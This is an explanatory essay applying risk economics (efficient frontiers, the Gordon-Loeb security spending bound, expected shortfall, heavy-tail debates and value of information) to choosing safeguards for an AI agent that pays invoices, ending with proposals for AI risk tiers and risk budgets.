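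Srivastava and Sah recommend finding an efficient frontier, the set of policies for which no alternative has both a lower total cost and a lower expected loss. Here the frontier contains only two combinations: A and B, and all three measures. A and C together are not on it because A and B together cost less and have the same expected loss. A company that needed the payment limit and chose from this frontier would buy all three measures and spend $20,000 a year more than necessary. To avoid this, it has to include tail loss in the comparison.

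### Preventing a loss or making it smaller

Economists have distinguished measures like B from measures like C since 1972, when Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker called the first self-protection and the second self-insurance. According to *The economics of self-protection* (Peter, 2024), they noticed that prevention costs the same whether or not the loss occurs, and does not make the loss any smaller if it does. A measure that limits the loss, by contrast, helps when the loss has left a person short of money.

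That makes loss limitation a substitute for ordinary insurance, since both help when a loss occurs. Prevention and insurance can be complements, according to *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection and Market Insurance within the Dual Theory of Choice* (Courbage, 2001). But the insurer must be able to observe and reward the prevention. Otherwise moral hazard is likely, as Ehrlich and Becker explain in a passage quoted by Healthcare Economist.

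It seems obvious that someone who dislikes risk more should also spend more on prevention. Dionne and Eeckhoudt (1984), in *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection and Increased Risk Aversion*, a short paper that appeared in a journal the following year, showed that this holds for limiting losses but not necessarily for preventing them. Take a company with wealth w that faces a loss ℓ and spends e on prevention, which lowers the probability to p(e). Its utility u(w) measures how much it values each level of wealth. It chooses e to maximise

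p(e) × u(w − e − ℓ) + (1 − p(e)) × u(w − e)

At the best level of spending, the benefit of another dollar equals its cost:

−p′(e) × [u(w − e) − u(w − e − ℓ)] = p(e) × u′(w − e − ℓ) + (1 − p(e)) × u′(w − e)

Greater risk aversion can strengthen the case both for and against spending on prevention. A more risk-averse company gives more weight to the gap between the good and bad outcomes, which favours prevention. But it also values each dollar more in the bad outcome, where it has already spent money on prevention that didn't work.

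Peter gives an example in which someone with 200 units of wealth has a 65% chance of losing 100. Spending 30 lowers the chance to 35%. The mean and variance of final wealth stay the same, with a mean of 135, but the worst outcome falls from 100 to 70. Someone who regards every halving of wealth as equally bad (logarithmic utility) would not spend the 30.

The reversal is less likely when the loss is rare. Peter cites later work by Jullien and colleagues, who found that greater risk aversion increases prevention if the probability of loss is below a threshold. The threshold is hard to apply because it depends on the people being compared, but it is easy to calculate what the invoice company would pay for each measure. With $12 million of capital and logarithmic utility, it would pay up to about $106,000 a year for B, the calls, and $151,000 for C, the payment limit. Both amounts are well above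 the $50,000 that each measure saves on average, and the payment limit is worth about 40% more to the company than the calls.

Prevention may also fail to work as intended. Peter reports that this makes the effect of risk aversion even harder to predict. This matters for safeguards whose real catch rate nobody knows.

### The 37% limit on security spending

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, are the source of a well-known rule that a firm should spend at most 37% of its expected loss on security. The number comes from a short calculation. Suppose spending z reduces the expected loss from M to M × e^(−az), where a measures how well the spending works. The firm minimises z + M × e^(−az), so it stops when the next dollar saves exactly one dollar:

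a × M × e^(−az) = 1, which gives z = ln(aM) / a

As a share of the original loss, this is ln(aM) / (aM), which is at most 1/e, or about 37%. The firm buys little security when it works badly, because it isn't worth the money, and also when it works very well, because a little is enough.

Gordon and Loeb proved the limit for two other families of curves. If an attack succeeds with probability v without any spending, spending z reduces that probability to v / (αz + 1)^β in the first family and v^(αz + 1) in the second. The second family implies that the most vulnerable systems may not be worth protecting. If attacks succeed 99% of the time without spending, raising the exponent from 1 to 2 only reduces this to about 98%. For an AI agent that attackers can nearly always fool, removing its access to money would then be better than buying more filters.

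The limit does not always hold. Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* constructs curves that satisfy Gordon and Loeb's conditions but justify spending close to 50% of the expected loss. Dropping the requirement that the curve's second derivative be continuous allows a share close to 100%.

The model also assumes a single threat and a firm that cares only about average losses. For the invoice company, with an expected loss of $200,000, the 37% cap on spending would be about $74,000. The duplicate check and telephone calls cost less than this, but the duplicate check and payment limit cost $80,000. The cap doesn't apply to a company that needs the payment limit to survive, because the model explicitly excludes catastrophic losses. The cap is also derived from smooth curves on which every dollar buys some protection, but the company can't buy half a payment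 limit for $30,000.

### Limits on expected shortfall and fixed limits on risk

A company can account for tail losses in at least three ways: it can minimise cost plus expected loss, do the same subject to a limit on expected shortfall, or rule out certain outcomes whatever the cost. Under the first approach, the invoice company would choose A and B. A $6 million limit on expected shortfall at 99% doesn't change this choice, because A and B already meet it. If the same limit applied at 99.5%, the company would have to replace B with C, because the expected shortfall with A and B is $10.05 million. A board that sets such a limit should therefore choose the confidence level as carefully as the dollar amount.

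Safety regulators often use fixed limits. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, suggests that a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 is generally intolerable for workers, and one above 1 in 10,000 for members of the public. It treats a risk below about 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between these levels, employers must reduce the risk until the cost of a further reduction is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This test goes back to *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 court case about the death of a coal miner.

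British law sets no fixed multiple for "grossly disproportionate", but the test requires more than ordinary cost-benefit analysis would. The test applies to people's safety rather than company money, but the invoice example illustrates it. C costs 1.2 times what it saves, which is too little to be grossly disproportionate, so under the test the company would have to buy it.

However, the order in which the company considers measures can matter. Suppose it rejects any measure that costs more than 1.5 times its expected saving. If it considers C first, it buys C and then rejects B, which would cost 1.8 times its remaining expected saving. If it considers B first, it buys B and then rejects C, which would cost 2.4 times its remaining expected saving, so the company remains exposed to the $10 million loss. It can avoid this by comparing whole combinations of measures.

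Mature industries usually combine fixed limits with probabilities. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations. They found that all five require firm guarantees against unacceptable events and use probabilities for the wider range of risks. They argue that current AI models are too opaque for such strong guarantees and call for research into systems that engineers can prove are safe. For some losses, though, the guarantee can come from outside the model. For example, a bank can enforce a payment limit without understanding how the agent works.

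### Weitzman and Nordhaus on heavy tails

All these calculations assume that the analyst can put a ceiling on the loss. Suppose instead that the company could lose $10 million with a probability of 1%, $100 million with 0.1%, $1 billion with 0.01%, and so on. Each of these losses adds $100,000 to the expected loss, so the total depends on where the analyst stops. If each tenfold larger loss were 20 times less likely, each would add half as much as the one before, and the total would approach $200,000. The analyst could not tell the two cases apart from a few years of records.

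The economist Martin Weitzman made a stronger version of this argument in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). He argued that when people have little data about extreme outcomes, they should assign them probabilities that fall only slowly as the damage grows. If losses hurt more as people become poorer, rare catastrophes can dominate the calculation. Under his assumptions, society should be willing to pay an unlimited amount to make the future slightly safer. Analysts can avoid this conclusion by limiting how bad they assume a catastrophe could be, but the result then depends heavily on that limit.

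William Nordhaus replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the result holds only if the tail is heavy enough and the harm to welfare grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. The second condition implies that people would give up almost everything to remove a tiny chance of extinction, and they plainly don't behave that way. He also pointed out that society can learn and change course before the worst happens.

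Nordhaus's reply is convincing for a single company, whose owners can't lose more than the company is worth. It is weaker for harm to everyone else, such as from a worm that spreads around the world in hours and leaves little time to change course. But the disagreement matters less where a limit can cap the loss. If the bank stops every theft at $5 million, the expected large loss is about $56,000 a year with the first tail above and $53,000 with the second, so the company can estimate it fairly well without knowing which tail is right.

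### Costs that the table leaves out

The yearly cost of a measure usually means licences and wages, but false alarms add to it. If clearing a wrongly blocked invoice costs $20 in staff time, a 1% false alarm rate on 50,000 invoices adds about $10,000 to the cost of the duplicate check. A 3% rate would add $30,000 and cancel the check's net saving.

Delays can add costs beyond staff time. If the payment limit holds up 40 legitimate payments a year, and each delay costs $300 in late fees and phone calls, C becomes $12,000 more expensive and the price of tail protection rises from $10,000 to $22,000. The agent may also no longer do some work, like the tasks that CaMeL left unfinished. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo from a meeting of experts at Oxford, recommends weighing the benefits of AI against its risks, but acknowledges that the benefits remain hard to estimate.

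A safeguard can also create new risks. The clerk may read invoices less carefully, knowing that a colleague will telephone the supplier. If the clerk's miss rate rises from 20% to 22%, routine losses grow by $10,000 and B's net saving of $5,000 becomes a net cost of $5,000. Staff may split large payments to stay below the payment limit, and the smaller payments could also fall below the amount that needs approval. A new checking tool that can read every invoice gives attackers another system to break into.

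Some benefits are missing too. For example, the telephone calls may uncover outdated supplier records, and a duplicate check will find people's mistakes. A company that adds only the hidden costs will buy too few safeguards.

### When a better estimate is worth more than another measure

The case for B depends on the estimate that the large theft has a 1% chance of happening each year. B's expected yearly saving is half of that chance times $10 million, so B is worth its $45,000 only if the true chance is above 0.9%. Suppose the company thinks the chance is either 0.5%, with a probability of two thirds, or 2%, with a probability of one third, which still averages 1%.

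| | Chance is 0.5% | Chance is 2% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy B | −$20,000 | $55,000 | $5,000 |
| Buy C | −$35,000 | $40,000 | −$10,000 |
| Buy neither | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Learn the chance first, then choose | $0 | $55,000 | $18,333 |

Without more information, the company buys B for an expected gain of $5,000. If it could learn the true chance first, it would buy B only in the riskier case and gain $18,333 on average. Perfect information is therefore worth up to $13,333 a year. Adding C to A and B would cost $35,000 a year more than it saved, so a company that cares about the average should pay for the estimate first.

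Real studies are imperfect. Suppose the company hires testers to send forged changes of bank details, and their verdict is right 80% of the time, whether the risk is high or low. There is a 40% chance that they will report a high risk, in which case the company would buy B for an expected gain of $30,000. Otherwise it would buy neither measure. Its average gain before paying for the study is therefore $12,000, which is $7,000 more than without the study. A $10,000 study would not pay for itself in one year, but it would in two if the estimate remained valid. It might not, because the model behind the agent changes every few months.

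Information has value only if it could change the decision. A company that cannot survive a $10 million loss needs the payment limit whether the chance is 0.5% or 2%, so it should not pay to find out which. It should pay instead to test whether the payment limit holds. Knowing the chance could change the decision of a company that must keep its expected shortfall within $6 million, because it needs no measure at 0.5%, but at 2% the telephone calls are not enough and it needs the payment limit.

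The company also remains exposed to losses while it waits for a study. If a loss could ruin the company and a temporary limit is cheap, it makes sense to set the limit first and use the study to decide whether to relax it.

### Risk tiers and budgets for AI

Recent proposals would also set such limits for AI developers. Caputo and colleagues want developers to sort systems into risk tiers by expected harm and to state in advance which mitigations each tier requires. The tiers might run from "acceptable" to "unacceptable", and developers would keep a system off the market if no mitigation could bring its risk down to an acceptable level. They would classify each system repeatedly, starting before training and continuing after release.

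The memo illustrates the tiers with pairs of probability and severity. An 85% chance of fairly insignificant harm or a 1% chance of serious harm might be acceptable, while a 95% chance of the former or a 5% chance of the latter might not. This is better than a single average because it keeps rare, serious harm visible, but the memo's example does not state what period the chances cover. Caputo and colleagues also note that society bears the combined risk from all developers. If 20 independent developers each had an acceptable 1% chance of causing serious harm, the chance that at least one would cause it would be 18%.

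When uncertainty is too large for useful numbers, the memo recommends tiers based on scenarios. The full scenario would define the highest tier, and partial versions would define the lower ones. If that is also impossible, developers would use tests of what the system can do. The choice of scenario matters, since a threshold based on a catastrophic attack on the power grid, for example, might be reached too late to be useful.

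Touzet and colleagues describe a possible division of labour in which developers would model the risks, independent experts would audit the models, and regulators would compare the results with limits set in advance. They leave the choice of limits to policymakers. This arrangement would prevent a developer from choosing a limit that its own product happens to meet, but regulators would still depend on probabilities that can be as uncertain as those for cyberattacks.

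*CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, November 2026) proposes a continuous risk budget instead of tiers. It divides an AI system's risk among its data, hardware and models, and gives each part a maximum budget. Monitoring software uses the system's behaviour to estimate how much of each budget it is using, and restricts the system when a part exceeds its budget.

Banerjee and Raju define risk as expected harm, so their budget limits only the average loss. The invoice company could meet a risk budget of $150,000 by buying only the duplicate check and still be exposed to the $10 million theft. CENTRY is designed to keep risks within budget with high probability, but this limits the chance that expected harm exceeds the budget, not the chance of a very large loss. The three components also leave out human oversight and outside tools, although Banerjee and Raju say users could add them.

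Fixed shares can also waste money. If a dollar spent on better data prevents $5 of harm and a dollar spent on the model prevents $2, the company should spend the next dollar on data, even if only the model is over its budget. A single budget for the whole system would let the company do this, and a separate limit on expected shortfall could address tail losses.
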